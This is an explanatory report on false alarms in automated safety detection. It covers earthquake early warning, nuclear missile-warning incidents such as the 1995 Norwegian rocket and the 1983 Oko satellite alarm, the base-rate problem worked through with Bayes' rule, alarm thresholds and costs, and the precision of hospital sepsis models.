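# False alarms in safety-critical automated detection, and what they show about automation without general intelligence

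## What a detection system does and what counts as a false alarm

A false alarm is a warning of a danger that is absent or very different from the one reported. False alarms occur wherever machines watch for something rare and harmful. Examples include seismometer networks that warn of earthquakes, radars and satellites that look for missiles, hospital bedside monitors, scanners that check visitors for weapons, and cars that brake automatically. Many false alarms only distract people briefly, but a few have stopped trains or put nuclear forces on higher alert.

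Some people also cite false alarms as a reason not to trust automation with safety-critical detection until it has general intelligence. A radar that mistakes a research rocket for a nuclear missile has no access to knowledge that a well-informed person would have used. General intelligence is the ability, in a person or a machine, to apply broad knowledge to situations nobody prepared it for. Narrow automation, by contrast, does one fixed task and cannot use knowledge from outside that task.

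Narrow automation need not be artificial intelligence in any current sense of the term. Many warning systems follow simple rules, and no part of them learns. A formula turns a few measurements into an estimate, and a fixed limit determines whether the system issues an alarm. Earthquake warning is a good example because the whole process takes seconds and its operators publish the timings.

### One earthquake warning, from the first waves to the brakes

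At 10:08 a.m. on 14 April 2025, a fault slipped about 13 kilometres below ground near Julian, a small town in San Diego County. ShakeAlert, the public earthquake warning system for California, Oregon and Washington, issued a message less than five seconds later. The system detects earthquakes that have already begun, rather than predicting them, and warns people before the strong shaking reaches them.

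That is possible because an earthquake sends out several kinds of waves at different speeds. According to the United States Geological Survey (USGS), which operates ShakeAlert, primary waves, or P-waves, travel about 3.7 miles (6 kilometres) per second and generally do not shake the ground hard. Secondary waves, or S-waves, travel at about 2.5 miles (4 kilometres) per second and do more of the damage. Sixty kilometres from the source, the P-wave arrives after ten seconds and the S-wave after fifteen. A seismometer close to the source picks up the P-wave much sooner, and its data cross a telecommunications network far faster than any seismic wave travels through rock. A warning can therefore reach a distant city before the S-wave does. People right above the fault get no benefit, because the shaking reaches them before the system can send an alert.

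Three seismometers near Julian registered the first waves within about two seconds. Software at a processing centre combined their readings to estimate the earthquake's location and size. According to ShakeAlert's post-event summary (2025), the system sent its first message 4.5 seconds after the fault began to slip. It gave a magnitude of 4.8 and a location that was 2.6 kilometres off. By then the shaking had spread to a radius of 9 kilometres. Santee, 42 kilometres away, had about 8 seconds before the shaking arrived, and San Diego, 64 kilometres away, had about 14.

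Magnitude measures an earthquake at its source, but a person in San Diego needs to know how hard the ground will shake in San Diego. *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy* (Minson, Baltay and colleagues, 2019) describes how a warning system uses magnitude to forecast local shaking. The software enters the magnitude and the distance into a ground motion prediction equation, which gives the median shaking to expect at that distance. The system raises an alarm if the forecast exceeds a set threshold. ShakeAlert's phone apps and Android phones alert a user when the estimated magnitude is at least 4.5 and the forecast shaking at the user's location is at least level III ("weak") on the Modified Mercalli scale, which ranks shaking by its effects on people and buildings. Android uses more urgent wording from level V ("moderate").

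Partner companies and agencies deliver the warnings for USGS, and LAist reported that notifications went to about 7 million phones that morning. Metrolink, the commuter railway of greater Los Angeles, links ShakeAlert to its trains' braking system. Metrolink's *Safety Innovation* (2025) records that three trains on its San Bernardino Line came to a full stop automatically, the first time the link had done this. Trains on other lines slowed down or only received information. Nobody approved any of these steps. Minson and colleagues point out that, unlike with most public warnings of natural hazards, neither scientists nor emergency managers have time to look at an earthquake alert before it goes out.

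The magnitude estimate kept changing after the first message. It peaked at 6.7 about 19 seconds after the start, while the estimated location drifted 15 kilometres west, and both stayed there through the last message. The real magnitude was 5.1, and a difference of 1.6 corresponds to roughly 250 times the energy. This alert is one of ShakeAlert's better-known successes, so any definition of a false alarm has to account for a successful alert whose final magnitude estimate was badly wrong.

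### The parts of a detector and its four outcomes

Earthquake detection follows a general pattern. A sensor measures a signal such as ground motion, infrared light or a pulse. A rule turns the readings into an estimate and compares it with a threshold to decide whether to raise an alarm. The sensor and the rule together make up the detector. A channel then carries the alarm to a person or machine that responds.

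Since the event is either there or not, and the detector either raises an alarm or stays silent, four outcomes are possible. An alarm for a real event is a hit. Silence during a real event is a miss. An alarm without the event is a false alarm, and silence without the event is a correct silence. (Minson and colleagues call the same four outcomes correct alert, missed alert, false alert and correct no alert.)

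The hit rate is the share of real events that raise an alarm. The Congressional Research Service's *The ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System* (2025) counts 41 public alerts and 12 missed earthquakes between October 2019 and September 2023. The software put seven of the missed earthquakes in the wrong place and underestimated the magnitude of the other five. If all 41 alerts count as hits, the hit rate was 41 out of 53, or 77 percent.

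The false-alarm rate is the share of event-free checks that raise an alarm. It is harder to define because someone has to decide what counts as a check. Minson and colleagues found this in their own simulations. If they added smaller and more distant earthquakes to their catalogue, the number of correct silences could grow without limit while the other three counts stayed the same, so they mostly ignored correct silences. A very low false-alarm rate may therefore reflect the number of event-free checks counted more than the quality of the detector. The rate also differs from the share of alarms that are false. People who receive the alarms notice only that share, because they have no experience of the silences.

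### Fixing the event before counting

From here on, a false alarm means an alarm that a detector or a sender raises when the event it reports is absent or is far from what the alarm reported. The phrases "the event it reports" and "far from" still need to be defined.

Suppose a factory's operators want a warning whenever ground acceleration will exceed 0.1 g, the level at which their equipment breaks. The system forecasts 0.2 g and sends an alert, but the ground reaches only 0.08 g. The earthquake was real, and the system may have estimated its location and magnitude perfectly, but Minson and colleagues would count the alert as false because the shaking stayed below the factory's limit. Such false alerts are unavoidable because observed shaking scatters around the median predicted by the system's formula by about a factor of two. When the researchers simulated an ideal system that knew every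 earthquake's final size and extent the moment it began, the system still produced false alerts.

If the factory had asked only to hear about earthquakes, the same alert would be a hit. The choice of standard also affects how we judge ShakeAlert's 41 public alerts. The Congressional Research Service describes the earthquakes behind them as causing light shaking and little damage. Most of the alerts were therefore unnecessary if the standard is damage, but most were presumably right if it is shaking that people can feel.

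Whether an alarm is false should be judged by the event that recipients take it to mean, because that is what they act on. The detector's own rule can't be the standard. A working detector raises an alarm exactly when the signal passes its threshold, so by that rule none of its alarms could be false.

A nuisance alarm, unlike a false alarm, is correct by the system's rule but calls for no response. Suppose a bedside monitor is set to sound at 120 heartbeats a minute, and a patient's pulse reaches 125 when he gets up to fetch a book. The alarm is correct, but the nurse has nothing to do. If the same monitor had signaled a dangerous heart rhythm, the alarm would have been false. Whether an alarm is false or a nuisance depends on its wording as much as on the electronics, and different fields draw the line in different places, which makes their published figures hard to compare.

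### A real earthquake of the wrong size

A warning about a real earthquake can still give a magnitude far from the true one. At 8:26 in the morning on 24 August 2026, a magnitude 4.7 earthquake struck Changning County in Sichuan, south-western China. Five seconds after it began, a private body in Chengdu, which English-language reports call the Institute of Care-life, announced a magnitude of 7.7 through its own warning network. That was three units too high, a difference of about 32,000 times in energy. According to the institute's figures in Global Times' *False alarm* (2026), the estimate fell to 6.4 at the sixth second and 3.7 at the seventh, then rose to 4.1 at the eighth. It was 3.9 at the sixteenth second and had settled there by the seventeenth, somewhat too low. The institute apologised and said that some deviation is inevitable when a system sends out information before the earthquake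 has ended.

Xu Xiwei, a professor at the China University of Geosciences in Beijing, told 中国新闻周刊 (China Newsweek), in *15年来最严重误报！谁有权发布地震预警？* (2026), that a warning system estimates magnitude from the first three or four seconds of recorded waves, and that the shorter the record, the larger the error. The model and the density of stations also affect the error. Early estimates can also be too low. *ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System performance* (2026) examines the magnitude 7.0 earthquake off Cape Mendocino, California, in December 2024, for which the first estimate, 15 seconds after the earthquake began, was 5.6.

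Some error is inevitable, but that does not excuse an error of three units. By the institute's own account, this was the largest deviation in the 15 years its network had served the public, and Xu suspected that the network had too little data to work with. The China Earthquake Administration said in a statement, published on Xinhua's Chinese site (新华网) as *中国地震局回应成都高新减灾研究所误报7.7级地震预警* (2026), that the official network's alert for the same earthquake went out after six seconds to more than 10 million users around the epicentre. The administration is not a neutral source, since the same statement accuses the institute of sending alerts without authority and under the official network's name (the institute denies misusing the name). The statement also omits the official network's first magnitude estimate. Still, the official alert went to the surrounding region, while the institute's went to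 phones and children's watches all over China.

The alert was arguably not a false alarm for people in Changning. An earthquake was under way, the official network also sent a warning, and the advice to take cover was sound even though the number was wildly wrong. The alert was clearly false for anyone a thousand kilometres away who ran downstairs because of a tremor that nobody there could feel. Alarms are therefore best judged place by place, and seismologists have a method for this. *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts* (2026), which evaluates the alerts for a 2025 earthquake in Turkey, divides the region into cells about 20 kilometres across and scores each one separately. A cell that received an alert but lay outside the area of target shaking counts as a false alert, whatever happened at the epicentre.

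This suggests judging whether an estimate was "far from" the true value by asking if the correct figure would have led the recipient to do the same thing. The Julian alert passes this test for San Diego, because the real magnitude of 5.1 was above the minimum for phone alerts and the shaking did arrive. It may fail for people at the outer edge of the alerted area, since an estimate of 6.7 extends the forecast shaking much farther than 5.1 would. The railway's account does not make clear whether the three Metrolink trains would have braked for a correctly measured earthquake. The Sichuan alert fails the test for most of the people who received it. So does the alert for a magnitude 9.9 earthquake that Japan's weather agency issued and withdrew in October 2026. The real event was a magnitude 6.9 earthquake in Russia, as Xinhua reported in *Japan weather agency apologizes for mistakenly issuing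 "9.9-magnitude" earthquake warning* (2026).

### A real rocket with the wrong meaning

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a four-stage Black Brant XII rocket from the island of Andøya to study the northern lights. Russian early-warning radars detected it, and for some minutes the Russian leadership had to consider whether a nuclear attack had begun. The radars had correctly measured a large rocket climbing fast.

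Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, reconstructed why the rocket resembled a Trident, the nuclear missile that American submarines carry. The rocket dropped its first two stages too low for the radars to detect. The third stage also burned out below the radar horizon, but momentum carried it into view, where it trailed the rest of the rocket at about the speed and distance of a Trident's discarded first stage. The fourth stage then climbed at a speed and height that matched a Trident under its second-stage engine. The nosecone also came off at about the right point. The rocket was flying away from Russia, which ought to have counted as evidence against an attack, except that its path crossed the route that missiles from the American Midwest would take to Moscow. A warhead exploding high on that path could have blinded the radars just before a larger strike.

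Russia has never released official details, so how the alarm then travelled is largely inference. Forden and colleagues write only that the rocket "most probably" set off automated alarms at the radar sites. President Yeltsin said the next day that he had activated his "nuclear football", the device that connects the president with his military advisers, for the first time. Russia's satellites had the American land-based missile fields in view, and Forden argues in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* that they must have shown that no massive attack was on its way. But they could not rule out Trident missiles launched from the oceans, which may be why the Russians reportedly followed the rocket for around ten minutes, until it was near the top of its flight, before ending the alert.

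Some Western analysts read the incident as a sign that Russian command and control might have failed, while Russian experts answered that it proved the system worked. They were talking about different things. The radar alarm was false, because its recipients took it to mean a possible attack and there was none. But the wider organisation, including its satellites and people, reached the right answer. Better radar measurements would not necessarily have supplied the missing information. The rocket's operators had sent out a launch notification in advance that would have explained the alarm, but a radar's matching rule cannot take in text. Of the cases here, this one best supports the argument for general intelligence.

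On the evening of 14 March 1980, American sensors detected missiles rising from the Kurile Islands, in the Soviet Far East. It was a training launch, which was not unusual, but the computers also calculated a "fan" for each missile, the area where it might land, and one fan included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, described the response in a memorandum the next day, *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980). The Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, changed its readiness at 21:30. Officers convened a threat assessment conference at 21:32, and the president's airborne command post began to roll down the runway. Five minutes into the conference it was clear that both missiles would land in Kamchatka, on Soviet soil, and the officers ended the call.

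The detected objects were missiles, but the forecast of where they would go was the problem, which makes the case closer to Sichuan than to Norway. It is also milder than either, because a fan describes what might happen, and an early fan that covers too much ground is not exactly an error. Odom thought the duty officers might have avoided calling the conference, but after listening in he judged that calling it was prudent. Counting the warning as a false alarm is defensible because it reported a threat to North America that did not exist, though it could also be called a correct warning of an unresolved danger.

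### Hawaii, where no detector was involved

The best-known false missile alert of recent times was not a detection system's false alarm, because no radar or satellite had reported anything. At 8:07 on the morning of 13 January 2018, phones across Hawaii displayed a message that began "BALLISTIC MISSILE THREAT INBOUND TO HAWAII". The state's emergency management agency was holding a drill. The Star-Advertiser's *FCC's final report on false missile alert cites human error* quotes the finding of the FCC, the federal communications regulator, that the employee who sent the alert had failed to hear or to understand that this was an exercise, and believed the threat was real. The agency's procedures did not require a second officer to confirm a missile alert. The agency took 13 minutes to announce on social media that the alarm was false and 38 minutes to send a correction through the alert system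 itself, according to the FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency* (2018).

For the public, this was a false alarm in the full sense. It provides no evidence about automated detection, because only a person misjudged the situation, but it does count against the idea that general intelligence protects against false alarms.

### The kinds of false alarm

Two kinds of false alarm remain. The plainest is an alert for an event that did not happen. On 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert warned of a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada. USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) states that the earthquake did not exist and that the processing centre had misinterpreted data from five seismometers. Because there was no earthquake, the alert was false under any choice of threshold or wording.

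Other alarms are correct but not useful, either because they are nuisance alarms or because they come too late. The Android evaluation puts late alerts in their own category, "Correct-BUT-NotUseful", and counts them against the system when calculating the share of cells that got a proper warning. The Congressional Research Service notes that ShakeAlert messages sent through the federal Wireless Emergency Alert system often reached phones after the shaking had started.

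| Kind | What was there | What the alarm reported | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| No event | Faulty signals and local noise | A magnitude 5.9 earthquake | Nevada, 2025 |
| Real event, wrong size or place | A magnitude 4.7 earthquake | Magnitude 7.7 | Sichuan, 2026 |
| Real event, wrong meaning | A research rocket | A possible nuclear attack | Norway, 1995 |
| Correct but useless alarm | Real shaking | The same shaking, too late | Late phone alerts |
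| Human error in sending | A drill | An incoming missile | Hawaii, 2018 |

The rest of this report deals mainly with alarms that have no event behind them and alarms that are wrong about the size, place or meaning of a real event, because in both cases the detector produced a wrong result. Correct but useless alarms are not false, and the report covers them only where they change how people treat the next alarm. Errors in sending alarms are part of the record of human performance, which any claim about what machines lack has to take into account.

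## Why rare dangers produce mostly false alarms

A detector with an excellent hit rate and an excellent false-alarm rate can still produce a hundred false alarms for every true one when the base rate is low, meaning the event occurs in very few of the detector's checks.

Suppose a detector makes 10 million checks a year, and the event is present in 100 of them. Its hit rate is 99 percent, so it raises an alarm in 99 of those 100 checks. Its false-alarm rate is 0.1 percent, so it also raises about 10,000 false alarms in the other 9,999,900. Only about 1 percent of all the alarms are true.

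### Bayes' rule for alarms

A detector's precision is the share of its alarms that are true. Bayes' rule, a theorem for working back from evidence to its likely cause, gives the precision from three numbers:

precision = (hit rate × base rate) / (hit rate × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

The top of the fraction is the share of all checks that end in a true alarm, and the bottom is the share that end in any alarm. For a rare event, 1 − base rate is almost 1, so precision depends mostly on how the false-alarm rate compares with the base rate. In the example, the false-alarm rate (1 in 1,000) is a hundred times the base rate (1 in 100,000), so there are about a hundred false alarms for each true one. Raising the hit rate to 100 percent would add only one true alarm. For half of the alarms to be true, the detector could raise only 99 false ones in almost 10 million checks, a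 false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000.

It would be wrong to conclude that the original detector's alarms are worthless. In terms of odds, Bayes' rule is a multiplication:

odds after the alarm = odds before the alarm × (hit rate / false-alarm rate)

The ratio in the brackets is 990, so the alarm is strong evidence of the event. But the odds of the event start at 1 to 99,999, and the alarm raises them to only about 1 to 101. The event is almost a thousand times more probable than it was before the alarm, but its probability is still only about 1%.

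### Computer intrusions and car crashes

People who judge such cases by intuition tend to ignore the base rate, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, examined this problem in software that searches computer logs for signs of an attack. He imagined a small site with a couple of dozen users and one security officer, who probably has other duties. Its computers write about a million log records a day. If there were two attacks a day and each left traces in ten records, 20 of the million records would contain signs of an attack, a base rate of 2 in 100,000.

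With a perfect hit rate and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, about 66 percent of the alarms would be true. If the hit rate fell to 70 percent, 58 percent of the alarms would still be true. But at a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, only around 2 percent would be true, even if the software detected every attack. Axelsson concluded that intrusion detection is limited mainly by how well it suppresses false alarms, more than by how well it recognises attacks. In the published tests he examined, several systems had false-alarm rates 10 to 1,000 times too high, though the best came close to the rate he considered necessary.

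He assumed his inputs and called the probabilities subjective. He also treated all intrusions as one kind of event and took a log of ten records as the unit to check. A different unit would change the false-alarm rate even if the software stayed the same. The argument still holds despite these simplifications, because harmless records outnumber hostile ones by so much that no reasonable adjustment would close the gap.

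Collision-warning devices in cars face the same problem. In *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) used Bayes' rule to argue that even a device with a high hit rate and a low false-alarm rate would produce mostly false warnings, because collisions are so rare in ordinary driving. Better radar and algorithms help, but practical limits on sensing make perfect detection hard to reach.

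Kass's *Unnecessary alarms* reports that about half of all forward collision alarms in studies of ordinary driving were unnecessary. In these nuisance alarms, the algorithm worked as intended but the driver responded little or not at all. The other half were not necessarily true warnings of a crash, because a driver may brake for a slowing car that he would never have hit. The finding is therefore compatible with the prediction that very few alarms come before a real collision.

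### Moving the threshold

An engineer can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, but the detector will then miss more real events, because their readings overlap with those from harmless conditions. The readings can be drawn as two bell curves along an axis of signal strength, with the left curve for harmless conditions and the right curve for real events. The threshold is a vertical line across both. The area under the left curve to the right of the line is the false-alarm rate, and the area under the right curve to the right of the line is the hit rate. Moving the line to the right reduces both rates.

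If the two curves are normal distributions with the same spread, the detector in the first example has peaks 5.4 standard deviations apart. Its threshold lies 3.1 standard deviations above the left-hand peak. Other thresholds would give the same detector very different results over the same 10 million checks:

| Threshold, in standard deviations above the event-free average | Real events detected, out of 100 | False alarms | Precision |
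|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | 99.9 | 100,000 | 0.1% |
| 3.1 | 99 | 10,000 | 1% |
| 3.7 | 96 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 4.3 | 88 | 100 | 47% |
| 4.8 | 75 | 10 | 88% |

So the operators could get a precision of nearly 50 percent without new technology if they accepted about 12 misses a year instead of one. Real detectors may well do worse, because the calculation depends on the far end of the left-hand curve, where readings occur at most once in 100,000 checks. A few harmless things that closely resemble the danger can make such readings much more common than a bell curve predicts.

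Engineers plot this trade-off as a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, with the false-alarm rate along the bottom and the hit rate up the side. The curve runs from the bottom left, where the detector never raises an alarm, to the top right, where it raises one at every check. Random guessing gives a straight line between these two points, and a useful detector's curve rises above it. Only the left edge of the plot matters for rare events. Axelsson ended the horizontal axis of one of his plots at a false-alarm rate of 0.01 percent, because the part of interest would have been too small to see on a full scale.

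*Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested RiskMonitor-G, a monitor that checks the planned path of a self-driving car. With its threshold set to allow one false alarm every two minutes, the monitor detected between 34 and 54 percent of collision episodes, depending on the driving software. With one false alarm allowed every 30 seconds, it detected 71 to 84 percent. The test was small, with 67 to 115 collision episodes for each driving program. Collision episodes were also frequent, with the planned paths entering a new one every 26 to 45 seconds, so the monitor's difficulty was overlap between safe and dangerous situations rather than rarity. On roads where collisions almost never happen, false alarms at either rate would vastly outnumber true ones.

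Designers can also set a limit on false alarms, then choose the threshold that gives the most hits within it. *Evidence of Absence* (2026) does this for a system that uses sound to warn drivers of hidden hazards. A limit of 1 percent per time window produced 58 false alarms per hour of hazard-free driving, enough to interrupt a driver about once a minute. Limits of 2 and 5 percent produced 107 and 262 per hour. The hazard-free recordings lasted only about six minutes in total, so one alarm more or less changes the hourly figure by almost ten.

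### What each mistake costs

How many false alarms are acceptable depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let p be the probability that the event is present, given the signal. An alarm is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false, where C_false is the cost of a false alarm. Silence is a mistake with probability p, so its expected cost is p × C_miss, where C_miss is the cost of a miss. Raising the alarm is the cheaper choice when

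p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false

which rearranges to

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

*Optimal Alarms for Vehicular Collision Detection* (2017) applies a cut-off of this kind to cars, and suggests as an illustration that an unnoticed collision might be ten times as bad as a false alarm. The cut-off is then 1/11, so the system should raise an alarm whenever the probability of a collision is above about 9 percent. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad, the cut-off drops to about 0.1 percent, and a detector may be doing what its operators need even if 99 percent of its alarms are false.

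The average number of false alarms per hit can still make a lower threshold look much better than it is. In the table above, lowering the threshold from 4.3 to 3.1 detects 11 or 12 more real events and adds 9,900 false alarms, which is more than 800 for each extra hit. That is only worth doing if a miss does over 800 times as much harm as a false alarm. The average across all hits at the lower threshold is only about 100 false alarms per hit.

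Minson and colleagues' model of earthquake warning counts the cost of acting on every alert, correct or false, and the cost of preventable damage after every miss. Their formula implies that a warning system is better for the user than no system only if its precision exceeds the cost of acting divided by the damage that acting prevents. Suppose a factory loses $1,000 whenever it stops a machine, and stopping the machine before an earthquake prevents $100,000 in damage. Precision must then exceed 1 percent, so the factory gains from a system even if 98 percent of its alerts are false.

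False alarms can also cause the same kind of harm as misses. Nadler, Young and Fisher, in *Evaluation of Two Stage Crash Warning System on Inner City Busses*, work through an example with made-up figures for a system that warns bus drivers about pedestrians. Hitting a pedestrian costs $2 million. A driver hits someone in one of every ten missed threats but also in one of every 100 false alarms, so a miss costs $200,000 on average and a false alarm $20,000. They compare three settings over 100 miles, with ten real threats and 100 harmless encounters:

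| Misses | False alarms | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | $456,000 |
| 1 | 3 | $278,000 |
| 0.1 | 20 | $439,800 |

The middle setting is the cheapest. If harmless encounters were ten times as common and the error rates stayed the same, the setting with the fewest false alarms would become slightly cheaper, at $816,000 against $818,000. The best threshold therefore rises as the danger becomes rarer, unless the cost of a miss rises too. The example assumes that drivers respond to warnings the same way even as false alarms accumulate, though Nadler and colleagues expect their responses to change.

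Satellite operators face a similar problem when two objects in orbit are about to pass close to each other. Moving the satellite every time would prevent nearly every collision. But *Inference on the Miss Distance in a Conjunction* (2025) argues that minimising missed detections regardless of the number of false alarms is impractical, mainly because collisions are so rare. Each unnecessary manoeuvre uses up onboard supplies and interrupts the satellite's work, and there may be hundreds of false alarms a year.

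When a false alarm would do far more harm than a miss, the cost rule justifies acting only if the danger is nearly certain. If the harm is 99 times as great, p has to exceed 99 percent. Nuclear retaliation against an attack that is not happening would start the war that a warning system is supposed to help prevent. Starting a bomber's engines does little harm, and the crew can switch them off again. The same signal can therefore justify starting the engines without coming close to justifying a missile launch, which is a good reason to respond in stages.

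### American missile warning, 1979–1980

The United States handled missile warnings in stages. After false alerts in June 1980, Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) published counts of the warnings in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* and described how officers decided whether a detection mattered. Infrared satellites detected the heat of burning rocket motors, and ground radars tracked the objects themselves. Four command posts received the results. NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, had one, the Strategic Air Command had another, and the Pentagon had a main post and an alternate.

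Satellites compared each infrared signal with earlier signals from Soviet missiles, but other phenomena in the atmosphere and on the ground could produce similar signals. Officers opened a missile display conference to evaluate a detection, and the conference ended when NORAD's commander judged whether the data showed a threat to North America.

If a threat seemed possible, the next stage was a threat assessment conference. This brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and could order preliminary steps to help forces survive an attack. Officers would call a missile attack conference, which included the president, only if the threat persisted.

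| Conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 | 3,703 |
| Missile display, possible threat | 78 | 69 | 147 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The 3,703 routine conferences in the first row, nearly seven a day, dealt with events other than threatening or ambiguous missile launches, so they were not false warnings of nuclear war. Officers called some of them only because someone had moved or reconfigured a sensor. The 147 conferences on possible threats, about two a week, are closer to what most people mean by a false alarm, though a conference to find out whether something is dangerous is not yet a warning that it is.

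Even the four threat assessment conferences had different causes. One followed a radar's misreading of a rocket body about to fall from orbit, another simulated data in a live computer system, a third the Soviet training launch from the Kurile Islands, and the fourth a faulty chip. In the last case, the command posts had already concluded that the data were wrong, and the duty officer called the conference partly to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat.

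No attack took place in those 18 months, so every alarm that reported one was false, and precision would have been zero even with a far better detector. For the same reason, the record cannot show how reliably the system would have detected a real attack. It does show how the stages reduced thousands of brief evaluations to four more serious ones, with no conference with the president. Hart and Goldwater described a continuing problem of making the sensors sensitive enough not to miss any launch, yet not so sensitive that irrelevant information overburdened the system. A low threshold at the first stage made sense because missing a launch would be far worse than taking a few minutes of a duty officer's time.

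### A measured precision from hospitals

Hospitals offer better data, because sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is common enough there to count both the cases a detector catches and the cases it misses. Sepsis is a leading cause of death among hospital patients in the United States. The Epic Sepsis Model, made by the medical software company Epic Systems, scores every patient's risk from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Epic reported in August 2025 that 731 hospitals were using version 2 of the model.

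Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the updated model on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. Sepsis occurred in 3.3 percent of the visits. With the threshold set to detect 60 percent of sepsis cases, between 13 and 26 percent of patients with an alarm developed sepsis, depending on the health system. The share was lowest at the University of Michigan, where sepsis occurred in 4.1 percent of visits and about 17 percent of those without sepsis set off an alarm. Applying Bayes' rule to these figures and the 60 percent detection rate gives the 13 percent measured there.

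Precision was much lower when each score counted as a separate prediction of sepsis within the next four hours. Only 2 to 4 percent of the scores above the threshold were correct. The software and patients were the same, but sepsis is far less likely in the next four hours than at some point during a stay. The area under the ROC curve, a common summary in which 0.5 means guessing and 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 for whole visits. A hospital that looked only at this number would not learn that most of the alarms were false.

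Some of the alarms may not have been false, because staff saw them and prompt treatment might have stopped a patient from ever meeting the criteria for sepsis. Treatment in response to alarms cannot explain the results in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026), because the model ran silently at three hospitals near Boston and staff did not see its scores. In 31,951 hospital stays, precision was 14.5 percent, or about six false alarms for each true one. For individual scores, it was about 4 percent, or 24 false alarms for each true one.

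The Boston figures also show that a lower base rate does not always mean lower precision. Sepsis occurred in 0.7 percent of patients under 34 and 7 percent of those over 69, yet precision was higher in the younger group (23 percent against 14 percent) because the false-alarm rate was much lower (0.8 percent against 32 percent). However, the model missed more of the younger patients' cases, with a hit rate of 35 percent against 67 percent.

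Better software can reduce false alarms. On the patients that Wong and colleagues studied, the new version of the model was roughly twice as precise as the original, which had a precision of 7 to 14 percent at the same hit rate. But most of the new version's alarms were still false, even though the condition it detects affects about one patient in 30 and is far more common than missile attacks or large earthquakes.

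### Why intelligence does not remove the limit

Bayes' rule applies to any observer, whether a simple formula, an experienced doctor or a machine with general intelligence. In the first example, an ideal reasoner who knew only the detector's record and that it had just raised an alarm would conclude that the event was about 1 percent likely. If a miss were 1,000 times as harmful as a false alarm, the best decision on that evidence would be to act on every alarm, even though about 99 in 100 would be false.

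A more intelligent observer might distinguish the danger from harmless events by recognising a pattern in the signal that a fixed rule ignores, or by looking for information elsewhere, such as the launch notification for the Norwegian research rocket. But if the danger and a harmless event still produce the same evidence, reasoning can't tell them apart. When the danger occurs once in 100,000 checks, even a highly intelligent observer must mistake harmless conditions for it less than once in 100,000 checks for most of its alarms to be true.

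## Harmless causes that look like the danger

Sensors detect dangers only indirectly. Early-warning satellites measure infrared light, radars measure radio echoes, and seismometers measure ground motion. Engineers choose such a signal because the danger reliably produces it, and the detector's rule treats the signal as the danger itself, even though other things can produce it too.

Engineers can check fairly easily whether the danger produces the stand-in their detector looks for, because they can try the detector on examples. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, for instance, tested a prototype of America's missile-warning radars on rockets launched from Cape Canaveral (Stone and Banner, 2000, *Radars for the Detection and Tracking of Ballistic Missiles, Satellites, and Planets*). It is much harder to check that nothing else produces the stand-in, because someone first has to think of the other things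 that might.

### Sunlight over Montana, 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a command bunker south of Moscow received a satellite alarm that the United States had launched a missile. The system then reported four more launches. Stanislav Petrov, the officer in command, correctly judged the alarm false.

The satellites belonged to a system called Oko ("eye"), which had gone on duty the year before. They detected missile launches by the infrared light from the hot gases behind a burning rocket motor. Sunlight contains infrared of the same wavelengths, and clouds and snow reflect it into space. The designers therefore had to keep reflected sunlight from setting off the detector. The choice of orbit helped, as Forden and colleagues explain.

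Each of the nine satellites circled the Earth every 12 hours in a long ellipse, between 1,200 and about 32,000 kilometres up. Once a day it reached its highest point over northern Europe. From there it viewed the American missile fields at a grazing angle, near the edge of the Earth's disc, so a rising missile would soon appear against black space, where few other things give off infrared light.

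The grazing view also helped a filter reduce reflected sunlight. Forden and colleagues believe the sensors admitted only a narrow band of wavelengths, around either 2.7 or 4.3 micrometres. Hot carbon dioxide in a missile's exhaust shines strongly in both bands, and hot water vapour does so in the first. The same gases in the cold atmosphere absorb light in these bands. Sunlight reflected from the ground or low clouds had to cross a long stretch of air to reach the satellite, and the air absorbed much of it.

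But the air also hid the missile at first. In the shorter band, the satellite could not see a missile until it had climbed to 10–15 kilometres, and in the longer band, 30–40 kilometres. The designers gave up roughly the first minute of a missile's flight in return for fewer false alarms. They may not have had much choice, because these satellites could detect a burning motor against space but not against the Earth's surface, according to *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002).

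On the night of the alarm, the satellite Cosmos 1382 was on watch, close to the top of its orbit. Forden and colleagues calculated that a straight line from the satellite through Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, the main American missile field, would have reached the sun when the alarm sounded. They suppose there were scattered clouds high above Malmstrom. Light from high clouds crosses much less of the absorbing air, so the filter would have lost much of its effect.

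The alignment would also have changed how the clouds reflected sunlight. A cloud normally scatters sunlight in every direction, so little of it reaches any one satellite. Near the autumn equinox, the sun, the missile field and the satellite could line up so that the clouds acted as mirrors and sent many times more light towards the telescope. As this alignment made different clouds reflect the sun, the system reported five launches one after another, which looked like a growing attack.

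So the grazing view, which the designers chose partly to prevent false alarms, probably helped to cause this one. It weakened ordinary reflections by making them cross more air, but it also pointed the satellite across the cloud tops towards the sun, where a mirror-like reflection is strongest.

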